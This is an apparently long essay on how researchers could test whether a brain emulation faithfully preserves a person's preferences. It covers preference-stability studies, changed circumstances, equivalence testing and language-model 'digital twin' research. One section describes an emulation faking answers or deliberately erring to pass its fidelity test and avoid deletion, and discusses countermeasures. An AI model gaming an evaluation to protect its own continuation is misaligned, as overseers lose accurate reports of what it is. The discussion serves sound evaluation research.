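Models fitted to a living person's choices can also differ from one session to the next. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, again with 60 pairs of invented patients per session, six of them repeated. The patients differed in up to eight details, including life years gained, child dependents, alcohol use and past violent crimes. It analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

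People changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers less often when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient than when the details were evenly split. Of the roughly 1,410 people who started the study, those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious, and less careful people might change their answers more often.

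Keswani and colleagues measured stability in two ways. Response stability is Boerstler and colleagues' measure of how often a person sticks to their usual choice on a repeated pair. For model stability, the researchers again compared the predictions of models fitted to each session, but corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

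If two sessions' models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6.

In principle, noisier choices lower response stability but not model stability. Suppose a man's model gives each dependent child a weight of 0.5 and each extra year of life a weight of 0.1, so that one child counts as much as five years. If his emulation's weights were 0.25 and 0.05, the ratio would be the same. The emulation's model would predict the same choice as his for every pair of patients, but its answers would be less consistent, so only response stability would fall. If the emulation's weights were instead 0.2 and 0.1, one child would count as much as only two years. Its priorities would have changed, so some predictions would differ and model stability would fall.

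In practice, the two measures overlap. Noisier answers also make the fitted weights less accurate, which lowers model stability even if the person's priorities haven't changed. Across participants, the two measures correlated at 0.65. The 404 people split into four groups at the median of each measure:

| | Models more stable | Models less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
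| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

The models from two sessions also agreed less when the gap between the sessions was longer, although the correlation was only −0.12. Errors from fitting a model to 60 choices should be about as large after two days as after a week, so they would not explain this trend. The trend is some evidence that people's priorities shifted slightly within two weeks.

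Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more on pairs they considered difficult, and concluded that the instability was more than random noise. This argument is less convincing. Noise is most likely to reverse close choices, so the logistic rule predicts the same pattern for someone with fixed priorities and a constant β.

### Why choices did not show the reason

People whose answers were stable tended to rely more on their most important detail as the sessions went on. They may have been tiring and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices would represent their values better than their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which, because both explanations predict the same choices. People whose answers and models were least stable kept using many details and changed how much weight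 they gave each one. They might have been answering carelessly, or they might not yet have settled on a view.

If an emulation gave more weight to life years and less to everything else, a fitted model would show the shift but not whether a scanning fault, fatigue or further thought caused it. Even good estimates of k, β or the weights show only what has changed, so researchers need other evidence to find out why.

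People can be asked for their reasons, but they describe their own reasoning imperfectly. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each detail had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers relied on few details but still rated several others as important, so their ratings matched their choices less well than did the ratings of people who used many details. A baseline should record both choices and explanations in every session. If the person always overstated how much they cared about waiting time, a good emulation should overstate it too.

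Researchers can also look at when the emulation's choices become simpler. If it uses fewer details towards the end of each session but returns to using more at the start of the next, fatigue is the likely cause. If it starts each new session with the simpler rule, the change has lasted beyond a single session. Researchers could run the same check on the person's baseline sessions to see whether the person had already begun to simplify before the scan.

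## Testing the emulation when its circumstances have changed

An emulation would wake up in a very different position from the person it came from. It might have no body, or only a simulated one. Engineers could back it up, pause it, and run it faster or slower than a brain. The person's heirs might own all of the person's property. The emulation would also know, or soon guess, that it was a copy. Any of these could make it choose differently from the baseline even if the scan and the model were flawless.

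When a preference seems to have changed, researchers have to choose between two explanations. One is fidelity loss, a difference caused by errors in scanning, modelling or running the emulation. The other is legitimate change, which the original person would also have undergone in the emulation's circumstances. Linssen and Koene expect needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading, and they warn that this shift will confound comparisons with the baseline, especially on tests of personality and spirituality.

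### Different choices from the same preferences

Sometimes the emulation's choices would change although its preferences had not. Speed is the clearest case. Suppose a man had a discount rate (k) of 0.01 per day, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $77 to him. His emulation runs at 100 times normal speed. While 30 days pass on the calendar, it lives through 3,000 subjective days, or more than eight years:

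V = 100/(1 + 0.01 × 3,000) ≈ $3

The emulation is exactly as patient as he was. But researchers who counted the delay in calendar days would calculate a k of 1, a hundred times his. Noise could explain only about an elevenfold change between single sessions, so they would report a serious fault in the emulation.

Researchers could avoid this mistake by stating delays in subjective time. At 100 times normal speed, 30 subjective days take about seven hours. The speed the emulation expects to run at after the test matters too. If it took the test at normal speed but expected to run 100 times faster from the next morning, a 30-day delay would still mean a wait of 3,000 subjective days. If it expected to be paused for the whole month, it would face no wait at all. Researchers need to decide how fast the emulation will run until the payment arrives, and tell it.

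Gifts complicate this. If the $100 is for the man's sister, she waits 30 days however fast his emulation runs. If the man cared about how long she waited, his emulation should still value the gift at about $77. If he cared about how long he had to wait to see her pleased, the emulation should value the gift at about $3. The baseline cannot show which wait he cared about, because both were the same length before the scan.

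Backups could make an emulation look reckless. Someone who refused any operation with a one in 1,000 chance of death might, as an emulation, accept an upgrade with a one in 100 chance of destroying the running copy, because engineers could restore the previous night's backup. This makes sense only if the emulation regards the restored copy as itself, so that it is risking a day's memories rather than its life. The practitioners surveyed in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* were divided on whether an emulation could be a genuine revival of the original person, so researchers should ask for the person's own view before the scan.

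An emulation may give away more than the person did because it pays no rent, or less because it has lost its house and must pay for its own computing, even if it is just as kind as the person was. Losing property would not necessarily make it more cautious. In *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann imposed losses on investors in an experiment while holding their expectations of risk and return fixed, and found no significant effect on risk preference. But losing everything one owns is a much bigger shock than a laboratory can impose.

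The table gives some predictions for an emulation whose values are intact. They are extrapolations.

| New circumstance | What might change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| No body | Interest in food, exercise and comfort | Choices about what happens to other people |
| Backups | Boldness about threats to itself | Gambles with money meant for someone else |
| 100 times normal speed | Patience per calendar day | Patience per subjective day |
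| Lost property | How much it gives away | How it divides money between two charities |
| Knowing it is a copy | How far it feels bound by the person's promises | Judgments about strangers in dilemmas |

### What upheavals do to living people

The nearest evidence on legitimate change comes from people whose lives have changed suddenly. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) concludes that attitudes to risk are moderately stable, but that economic crises, natural disasters and ageing can shift them, and that stress and emotion can shift them temporarily. She suggests treating a preference as a range of values around a fairly stable average, rather than as a fixed number.

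Ordinary financial trouble doesn't seem to change people's patience much. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), Meier and Sprenger gave the same 22 choices in two consecutive years to people who came to a Boston centre for free tax help. Each choice was between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one person in ten was paid according to one of their choices. Among the 203 people whose two sets of choices could be compared, 73% of choices were the same in both years, and the correlation between the years was 0.46. Tax records showed that 27% of these people had gained at least 30% in income and 17% had lost at least 30%. Changes in income, employment and family mostly did not predict whose patience would change or in which direction. The study is thin evidence about job loss, since only about 13 people had newly become unemployed.

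Other economists have found less stability. Haushofer and Fehr (2019) report the finding stated in their title, *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*. The World Bank's *How stable are time preferences?* compares Meier and Sprenger's study with one by Dean and Sautmann, who followed 1,017 households and were less optimistic about stability.

Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) studied family events in *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences*, using official records on the same Dutch workers as in their study of risk measures. Nearly all the effects they found were in people who had married, divorced or had a first child in the most recent year. The 21 newly divorced people took fewer risks in one of two paid measures, and the 61 new parents took more risks in one. Both groups rated themselves as more patient, but their paid choices were no more patient than other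 people's. The 64 newlyweds gave more in a paid game. Three events, eight measures and three years make 72 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance, so some of these results may be flukes.

Earlier studies of parenthood suggest the opposite. Bokern and colleagues describe German research in which people said they were less willing to take risks even before their first child was born, then returned to their original level within a few years. If uploading has a similar effect, the person may begin to change as the scan approaches, and sessions from the last year of the baseline could show the change.

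A German study shows why circumstances and preferences need separate measures. Married people held riskier investments than single people but said they were less willing to take risks. Marriage may have made them better able to afford a loss without making them more willing to take risks.

Disasters have had inconsistent effects. Bokern and colleagues cite one review that found no clear pattern in the research on disasters and economic crises, and another that found that studies of the COVID-19 pandemic often disagreed about the direction of change. Kahsay and Osberghaus found in *Storm damage and risk preferences* that heads of households in Germany became more willing to take risks after a storm had damaged their health or finances. A new role may matter as much as a shock, since *On the stability of preferences* reports a large increase in willingness to take risks among people who became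 self-employed.

If an emulation became far more impatient or reckless on every measure and stayed that way for years, the change would be larger and longer-lasting than most upheavals seem to produce in people. This would be only moderate evidence of fidelity loss, because uploading is a bigger upheaval than divorce, and an average effect near zero can hide large individual changes in opposite directions.

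### How well people foresee their own changes

Before the scan, researchers could ask the person how they expect to change. Any change the person predicted would then count as legitimate. But people may be poor at such predictions.

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) had 2,717 people rate the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Half then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to ten years later. People expected less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the same decade of life. The gap was smaller among older people, but even those over 50 showed it.

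In *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), Jarrett objected that the researchers had not followed anyone over time, so faulty memories might explain the gap. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by comparing their personality results with a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. The intraclass correlation between the two tests was 0.52, close to the 0.51 for remembered change and well below the 0.65 for predicted change. But the survey used a different questionnaire. Jarrett also pointed out that someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction can do no better than predict no change.

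Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Across measures of personality, values and general knowledge, the students underestimated the size of their future change by about 0.7 standard deviations. They were particularly bad at foreseeing declines. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but their scores fell by an average of 12.

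Random variation in a person's ratings probably exaggerates the gap between predicted and actual change. Actual change compares ratings from two sessions, while the prediction and the rating it starts from come from a single session, so this variation adds much more to the actual change than to the predicted one.

Not everyone underestimates how much they will change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, compared 2,390 Americans' predictions of their future life satisfaction with their ratings nine years later. They found that 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach and colleagues used the same survey to conclude that people do underestimate change. Both papers can be right, because the average change was larger than the average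 prediction (0.97 points against 0.82 on an 11-point scale) even though most people did not underestimate theirs. The bias may also vary by culture. According to *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their values to change less than they remembered them changing, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

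The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a deeper reason for doubt in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, perhaps including having a child, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. In Paul's best-known example, someone can choose to become a vampire, and every friend who has done so recommends it. Their enthusiasm is hard to weigh because they are judging with a vampire's preferences. If uploading is transformative in this sense, the person cannot forecast the emulation's preferences by imagining its life, and the emulation's satisfaction with its new values would not show that the original would have accepted them. Later candidates for emulation might learn from people who have already been emulated, as future parents learn from parents, but the first person could not.

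Forecasts are still worth recording if the questions are specific. Researchers could name one circumstance at a time and ask for a range rather than a single answer, which partly addresses Jarrett's point about direction. Suppose a man gives a stranger $5 out of $20 and predicts that his emulation, with no rent to pay, will give between $10 and $15. His forecast would provide an innocent explanation for a gift of $13 but make a gift of $1 more suspicious. However, the emulation may remember the forecast and try to fulfil it. A wrong forecast also proves little by itself, since living people often fail to predict how they will change.

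### When to give the first test

Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first battery directly after the upload, under defined conditions. The results should then mostly reflect the new substrate, because the emulation would have had little time to revise its view of itself.

The argument for waiting to test the emulation is that its first hours may be the least typical of its life. People waking from a general anaesthetic are often confused, and the emulation may also have to cope with an unfamiliar body, missing memories and the news that the person has died. If it kept all $20 in a giving game an hour after waking, that would be weak evidence about its generosity.

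A reasonable compromise is to start the battery once the emulation has passed the baseline's short tests of memory and comprehension twice in a row, several subjective hours apart. It could then repeat the battery after a week, a month and six months of subjective time. Disorientation should fade between the first sessions. If the emulation still fails the short tests after several days, researchers should suspect a cognitive error and investigate without further delay.

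The first session should take place in the virtual room where the person made some of their baseline choices. This controls for the surroundings, but not for the emulation's knowledge that it has no other life.

### Timing, pattern and reasons

Repeated sessions show when a change began. An error in the scan is present from the start, whereas people usually take time to adapt. A drop in generosity in the first valid session therefore suggests fidelity loss, and a slow decline over six months suggests adaptation. Both inferences can be wrong, because the emulation has no rent to pay from its first day and may change its giving at once, and errors can build up slowly. A model that learned slightly wrongly would drift further from the original every month, and Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it.

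A second clue is which choices have changed. If an emulation has backups, they are a good explanation for it being bolder only about threats to itself, but a poor one if it also gambles recklessly with money meant for its sister. This clue is misleading when a fault is narrow, such as one that removes only the fear of injury. It can also mislead when a legitimate change affects other choices, since someone who no longer fears death might reasonably worry less about money.

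Researchers can also ask the emulation for its reasons and consider whether the original person would have accepted them. To help with this, the person could list before the scan which changes they would and wouldn't accept. A woman might write that she wouldn't mind if her emulation lost interest in cooking, but that if it stopped phoning her brother, it would have lost something she cared about. If the emulation did stop phoning him and explained that he was only the original's brother, her list would be evidence that she would have rejected that reason.

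Good reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because an articulate emulation with a motivational error could invent a convincing argument for whatever it now wants. The list has limits too, because people will leave off possible declines they don't think of, and Paul's argument implies that the woman may be rejecting a change she does not understand.

### Running one saved state in different settings

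Researchers could save an emulation's state just before a test, run it in one setting, then return to the saved state and run it in another, which is impossible with a living person. The emulation would not remember the first run during the second, so practice could not explain a difference between them.

Suppose a man gave $5 out of $20 and his emulation gives $14. Researchers start a second run from the same saved state, but this time the emulation has to pay for its computing, as the man had to pay rent. It gives $6. The bills account for $8 of the $9 difference, and noise could easily account for the remaining dollar.

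But the experiment doesn't show that the man would have reacted in the same way to no longer having bills. He might have given only $9, in which case a fault has made the emulation overreact. Researchers could check by paying his rent for three months before the scan and having him play the game again during that time. The experiment also fails if the emulation doesn't believe the bills are real, or if a fault appears only in some settings.

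Running the emulation 100 times from the same saved state in one setting would show how much chance affects its choices. Every run would start in the same mood, so researchers would need states saved on different days to average out the effects of mood.

Researchers could also keep the circumstances the same and change the model. Linssen and Koene note that it is easy to run versions of an emulation with different numerical precision or different time steps (the intervals at which the computer updates the model). If the emulation gave $14 with coarse steps and $6 with fine ones, the simulation would be at fault, since the circumstances had not changed. If every version gave $14, they could rule out the time step but not an error in the scan, which all the versions would share.

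### The ethics of reruns

Linssen and Koene say there is no agreement on the moral status of an emulation. If each run has the status of a person, every rerun creates someone who may have to learn that the original has died, take a test and then be stopped. The person can consent to this before the scan, and every copy would remember consenting, but a copy might still object when it was about to be stopped. Some test settings, such as simulated hunger or a credible threat of poverty, could also be cruel.

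Deleting the copies afterwards would be hard to defend, and it would also spoil the experiment. A copy that expects to be deleted tonight has no reason to wait 30 days for $100, so it would look extremely impatient. Promising it a future and then deleting it would be a serious betrayal. Researchers could instead pause each copy and guarantee to restart it later, but six people might then have an equal claim to the same marriage.

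These problems are a reason to run as few copies as possible. Testing every combination of five circumstances, each present or absent, would take 32 runs, while changing one at a time from a common starting point takes six. In many cases, one continuing emulation could instead spend a week with bills to pay and a week without. It would remember both weeks, which makes the comparison less reliable, but nobody would have to be stopped. Reruns would then be a last resort for serious differences that nothing else can explain. An independent board, rather than the builders, should decide whether to do them.

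### An emulation with a reason to pass

An emulation might lose its legal standing, or be altered or switched off, if researchers decided it was not a faithful copy. It would therefore have a strong motive to repeat the original's answers, many of which it would remember, instead of giving its own. Linssen and Koene mention that people may fake good or bad results on tests, and that test designers can include checks for exaggeration and inconsistency.

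Testing the emulation on decisions the person had forgotten, and checking whether its match rate exceeds the retest ceiling, would expose some faking. But an emulation that knew about the ceiling could make some deliberate mistakes, and one that understood its former self well could work out what the person would have said even to a new question.

Weakening the emulation's motive to fake may be more effective than trying to catch the faking. Before the scan, the builders could make a binding promise that a failed test would never lead to deletion or to changes the emulation had not agreed to. The person could check the terms, and the emulation would remember them. The promise works only if the emulation trusts whoever is in charge at the time of the test, perhaps decades later.

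Researchers could also run the first test without telling the emulation that it was an emulation. If it woke in the familiar virtual room, it might mistake the test for another baseline session and see no reason to pretend. The person would have to agree to this in advance, and researchers should remind them before every baseline session that the emulation might one day begin in the same way. The person and the emulation would then both take the test unsure which of the two they were. The plan would fail if the emulation remembered going into hospital for the scan. Even if it worked, the people who had misled the emulation would have to tell it the truth afterwards.

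Some emulations might want to fail the test, perhaps to escape the original's debts or marriage, or to persuade the operator to end the simulation. An emulation that lies isn't necessarily inaccurate, because the original might have lied under the same threat.

It would help to let the emulation report a change honestly by asking it, for some questions, both what it chooses now and what it thinks the person would have chosen. If it says it would give $14 and the person would have given $5, it understands the original and is open about the difference, and researchers can then ask why. If it answers $14 to both questions but the person gave $5 in the baseline, it may have changed without noticing.

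## Deciding whether the emulation matches

After testing, researchers would need a rule for deciding whether the two sets of scores match. Any rule can reject a faithful emulation (a false alarm) or accept a faulty one (a missed error). The rule belongs in the analysis plan that researchers write before the scan.

### Why "no significant difference" is a poor pass mark

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds the smallest detectable change, a threshold that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. Passing any emulation that shows no significant difference from the original would reward bad testing, because a noisier test has a higher threshold. Builders could get their emulation to pass just by keeping the test short, which makes it noisier.

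Suppose a woman gives a stranger an average of $8 out of $20, and her gifts vary between sessions with a standard deviation of $2. A fault has lowered her emulation's long-run average to $5. If she completes one session before the scan and her emulation completes one after it, the difference between their gifts would not be statistically significant 81% of the time.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they will accept, and then pass the emulation only if the data rule out a larger one. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. An emulation whose true difference is as large as the margin passes at most 5% of the time.

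If the margin is $3 and there are six sessions before the scan and six after, the interval extends $1.90 on either side of the measured difference, so the emulation passes only if its average gift is within $1.10 of the woman's. With only one session before and one after, the interval extends $4.65 each way, and no result could pass.

| Rule | Sessions before and after | Perfect copy passes | Copy that gives $3 less passes |
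|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 1 and 1 | 95% | 81% |
| No significant difference | 6 and 6 | 95% | 26% |
| Equivalence within $3 | 6 and 6 | 66% | 5% |
| Equivalence within $3 | 6 and 24 | 90% | 5% |

If half of all emulations had this fault and the rest were perfect, 46% of those that passed under the first rule would be faulty, compared with about 5% under the last. The equivalence test fails more perfect copies, but extra sessions with the emulation recover most of them.

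Researchers cannot determine from statistics how large the margin should be. The person could say how big a change they would mind, and researchers could check that the margin is smaller than the shifts that brain damage or drugs have caused in living people. They should also check that a perfect copy has a reasonable chance of passing. For it to pass 90% of the time, the margin has to be about 3.3 times the standard error of the difference, or $3.80 with six sessions on each side.

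If the interval lies entirely within the margin, the emulation matches. If it lies entirely outside, the emulation does not match. If it crosses the edge of the margin, the result is undecided, and researchers need more data.

### Testing many measures at once

Suppose a battery has 20 independent measures and researchers test each for a significant difference at the 5% level. Even a perfect copy would fail one measure on average, and it would fail at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

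The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each becomes 0.25%, and a perfect copy fails at least one test only about 5% of the time. But a difference then has to reach 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count, so the tests miss more real faults.

Researchers could instead combine the measures by dividing each difference by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up. For a perfect copy, the total over 20 measures averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time. This combined test is better than the Bonferroni correction at detecting a fault that shifts every measure slightly. If every measure moved by one standard error, the combined test would detect the fault about 78% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction about 35%. If a single measure moved by four standard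 errors, the combined test would detect the fault about 64% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction about 84%. An analysis plan could include both tests, each with a 2.5% chance of rejecting a perfect copy.

Another option is to repeat any measure the emulation fails. A perfect copy would fail the same measure twice in the same direction nearly 1% of the time. The rate would be only about 0.1% if the two comparisons were independent, but both use the same baseline sessions, so if those sessions were unusual, the same error appears twice. Across 20 measures, the chance of at least one repeated failure would be about 17%, compared with a 64% chance of at least one failure without repeats.

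Requiring an emulation to pass every equivalence test could reject even a perfect copy, though it wouldn't make it easier for a faulty one to get through. A perfect copy with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would have only a 12% chance of passing them all. A sensible plan is to name about five main measures in advance and use the rest to help explain any mismatch.

Real measures overlap, so all these percentages are approximate. Researchers could find the actual false alarm rate by putting living volunteers through the same schedule and applying the whole rule to them. If 15% of unchanged people failed to match themselves, the rule would probably reject about 15% of perfect copies.

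### Identifying the original among other people

An emulation could pass several equivalence tests because the original was an ordinary person. Researchers therefore also need an identification test to check whether the emulation's answers are closer to the original's than to other people's or to the average answer.

Testers could give the battery to 99 other people of the same sex as the original and of similar age, education and background. A computer would then rank these 99 records and the original's by how closely each matches the emulation's answers. If the emulation had kept nothing specific to the original, the original's record would come first 1% of the time.

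The test needs many measures. On a single measure with a retest correlation of 0.67, a perfect copy would score closer to its original than to a random stranger only 67% of the time. Combining 20 independent measures of the same reliability raises that to about 99%.

The population's average answer is a harder benchmark to beat than a stranger's answer, because it is rarely far from anyone's. If a measure's retest correlation is below 0.5, one session from a perfect copy will typically be closer to the population average than to one session from the original, at least by squared distance. Averaging several baseline sessions solves this. With a retest correlation of 0.44, the average of six sessions has a reliability of about 0.83.

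An identification test requires only that the emulation resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else, as does level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. An emulation could pass and still differ from its original, so researchers need the equivalence tests too.

### Copies made by language models

The nearest precedent for these comparisons is research in which language models imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues studied 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised in 2026 with a newer model). An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire and five economic games with real payouts. Two weeks later, they repeated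 everything except the interview.

The researchers made the copies by giving Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 information about one person and telling it to answer as that person would. The best copies received the interview transcript and the person's other survey answers, but never the answer they had to predict.

| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
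|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |
| Copies given interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Copies given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The most common survey answer, or the average game choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |

On the survey, the best copies closed about two thirds of the gap between demographic copies and the people themselves, but in the games they did no better than guessing the average for everyone.

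Park and colleagues also report a retest correlation of 0.90 for the games, which seems to contradict the modest figures from other studies of repeated games. They calculated it within each person, by correlating the person's five choices in one session with the same five choices in the other. This mostly reflects that some games draw larger amounts than others from nearly everyone. To judge whether a game distinguishes one person from another, researchers need the correlation across people within that game, which the paper's supplement provides:

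| Choice | People's own retest | Copies given interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Amount given in the dictator game | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Share returned in the trust game | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Contribution to the public good | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The paper is still best known for the 85% figure in its 2024 version, which used an older model. That figure is a ratio: the copies matched people's survey answers 85% as often as the people repeated their own answers. Such ratios can make the copies look more accurate than they are, since giving the most common answer to every question would now score 75% on the same scale. The current version puts more weight on the raw percentages and leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions.

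Park and colleagues also ran equivalence tests on five psychology experiments, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. None of the copies made with Claude Opus 5.5 passed in any experiment, mostly because they greatly exaggerated the effects. In one experiment, though, the best copies failed because the estimates were too noisy. Describing a stranger in dehumanizing terms had almost no effect on willingness to harm him for money, either in people (0.04 standard deviations) or in the best copies (−0.06). Neither effect was significant, and they were only 0.10 apart, but even with about 1,000 people, the true gap could have been larger than 0.2.

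### Larger batteries and new questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, so that anyone could build and test copies of them. When people repeated 17 tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of 81.7%. For questions with numerical answers, accuracy is 1 minus the size of the error as a share of the possible range, so even a poor guess scores fairly high. The full list of measures in the published version, *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), shows that the retest covered only experiments on biases in reasoning and a survey about prices. People played the dictator, trust and ultimatum games and answered the questions about patience and risk only once, so the dataset has no retest ceiling for most of the measures that matter here.

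In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to accept hiring by algorithm. For each outcome, they correlated people's answers with those of their copies, which they call digital twins. The correlation averaged only 0.20.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
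|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy figures look less respectable when compared with those for random answers. Hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the accuracy the model achieved with 14 demographic facts.

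Peng and colleagues also made comparisons that could serve in an identification test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detailed copies' answers were 0.25 away from those of the people they imitated and 0.18 away from those of a model given no information about anyone. In Park and colleagues' survey, the best copies were closer to their own person, agreeing with that person on 73% of answers and with an uninformed model on 64%. Copies given only demographic facts agreed with their own person on 61% of answers and with the uninformed model on 75%.

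Another useful comparison for an emulation would be a language model given only the person's age, sex, race and politics, which would answer with the stereotype of such a person. In Park and colleagues' retest, real people's answers matched that kind of stereotype about 60% of the time. If an emulation matched the stereotype much more often than its original did, it would have lost some of what made that person unusual.

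### How far these results apply to an emulation

The copies did well on questionnaires but not on choices with money at stake. Noise explains only part of this. When Park and colleagues corrected for it, the average correlation for interview-based copies rose only from 0.11 to 0.19. The copies' choices also stayed close to the model's default choices. In the trust game, people sent an average of 68% of their money, the best copies sent 52%, and a model given no information about the person sent 50%.

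These results show that a good questionnaire score cannot replace a test with real stakes, as the patients with frontal damage also suggest. They don't predict that emulations will do badly in games, because a language model has to infer from a life story how someone would divide $5, whereas an accurate emulation would make the choice with a model of the circuits the person used.

In the survey results, software that reproduces no part of anyone's brain came within seven percentage points of people's own consistency. Copies based on interviews alone matched 69% of answers, and still matched 67% after the researchers deleted 80% of each interview. A similar score from an emulation would therefore be weak evidence that the scan had captured the person's values. This matters most if builders fill gaps in the scan with a model trained on human behaviour, because that model could supply sensible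 answers where the person's own circuits were missing.

To guard against this, researchers could build a language-model copy from the person's interviews and records, and require the emulation to do better than the copy on held-out items. They could also compare consistency, since a faithful emulation should repeat its answers about as often as the person did. When Park and colleagues asked the same survey questions twice, their best copies repeated 95% of their answers, while people repeated 80%.

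### Why tuning spoils the test

If builders adjust an emulation until it reproduces the person's baseline choices, the match shows only that the adjustments fit those choices. For example, they might correct its stinginess in a $20 game by making it indifferent to money. It would then give the right amount in that game, but it would no longer bother to save, bargain or work for pay.

Park and colleagues give an example of a score that improved without better knowledge of the individual. They trained another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers to the test questions and tested it on other participants. When the model also had each person's interview and surveys, its error in the games was 0.24, lower than that of any copy made with Claude. But it achieved this by predicting the same answers for nearly everyone. A version trained with demographic facts alone predicted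 identical answers for every participant in all five games, and its error was still only 0.25.

Familiar questions can mislead in a similar way. Peng and colleagues tested whether copies tend to stick with a preselected option, as people do. The copies showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model had learned the published result from its training text.

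Builders can spoil the test by choosing between versions of an emulation, even if they never train on the answers. Suppose they make 20 versions, each of which would match 70% of the person's answers in the long run. They test them all on the same 100 questions and keep the one with the highest score. If chance affects each version independently, the winner will score about 79% on average, close to the ceiling for someone who repeats 80% of their own answers. On new questions, it would average 70%.

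Held-out items prevent this only if researchers use them once. If an emulation fails and the builders repair it using the results, the old items become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones. The baseline should therefore include a sealed reserve of extra items.

### A worked verdict

Ruth, a fictional retired teacher, took the battery six times before her scan, and her emulation has taken it six times since. The analysis plan included five main measures and a margin for each. The noise figures come from Ruth's own sessions and from volunteers.

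| Measure | Margin | Ruth | Emulation | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience (half-life of a reward) | Discount rate within a factor of 4 | 90 days | 60 days | Discount rate 0.7 to 3.4 times Ruth's | Match |
| Benevolence, centred score | 0.6 points | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.45 to 0.25 | Match |
| Hard dilemmas approved, out of 20 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | Match |
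| Given to a stranger, out of $20 | $3 | $8 | $3 | −$6.90 to −$3.10 | Mismatch |
| Photographs sorted before stopping | 50 | 200 | 170 | −58 to −2 | Undecided |

The photograph result would have passed a test for "no significant difference", since the drop of 30 photographs is only 1.7 standard errors. The equivalence test leaves it undecided, because the emulation might really stop as many as 58 photographs earlier than Ruth did. An undecided result is not a sign of a fault, because with these margins and six sessions on each side, even a perfect copy would match on all five measures only about 30% of the time.

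The plan allowed for one extension, so the emulation took the battery 18 more times. The extra runs would raise a perfect copy's chance of five matches to about 77%. The emulation's average rose to 180 photographs, and the interval for its difference from the person's average was −43 to 3, which is a match. Its average gift was $3.20, and the interval for the difference was −$6.30 to −$3.30, so the mismatch remained.

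Noise is very unlikely to have caused the mismatch. If the noise in each session was independent, a perfect copy would produce a mismatch on this measure less than once in 10,000 tests. If the noise in sessions of the same block correlated at 0.3, the interval from the first six sessions would have widened to run from −$8 to −$2, and the result would have been undecided. The volunteers' data would show whether a correlation that high was realistic.

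The identification test used 100 held-out questions. Ruth had repeated 80% of her own answers, and the emulation matched 77% of them. The closest of 99 similar women matched 68%, and the most common answers matched 59%. The emulation is therefore recognizably a copy of Ruth. But a language-model copy built from her interviews and records matched 71%, and 100 questions are too few to be confident about a six-point gap. If one copy was right and the other wrong on a quarter of the questions, it would take more than 250 questions to distinguish that gap from chance.

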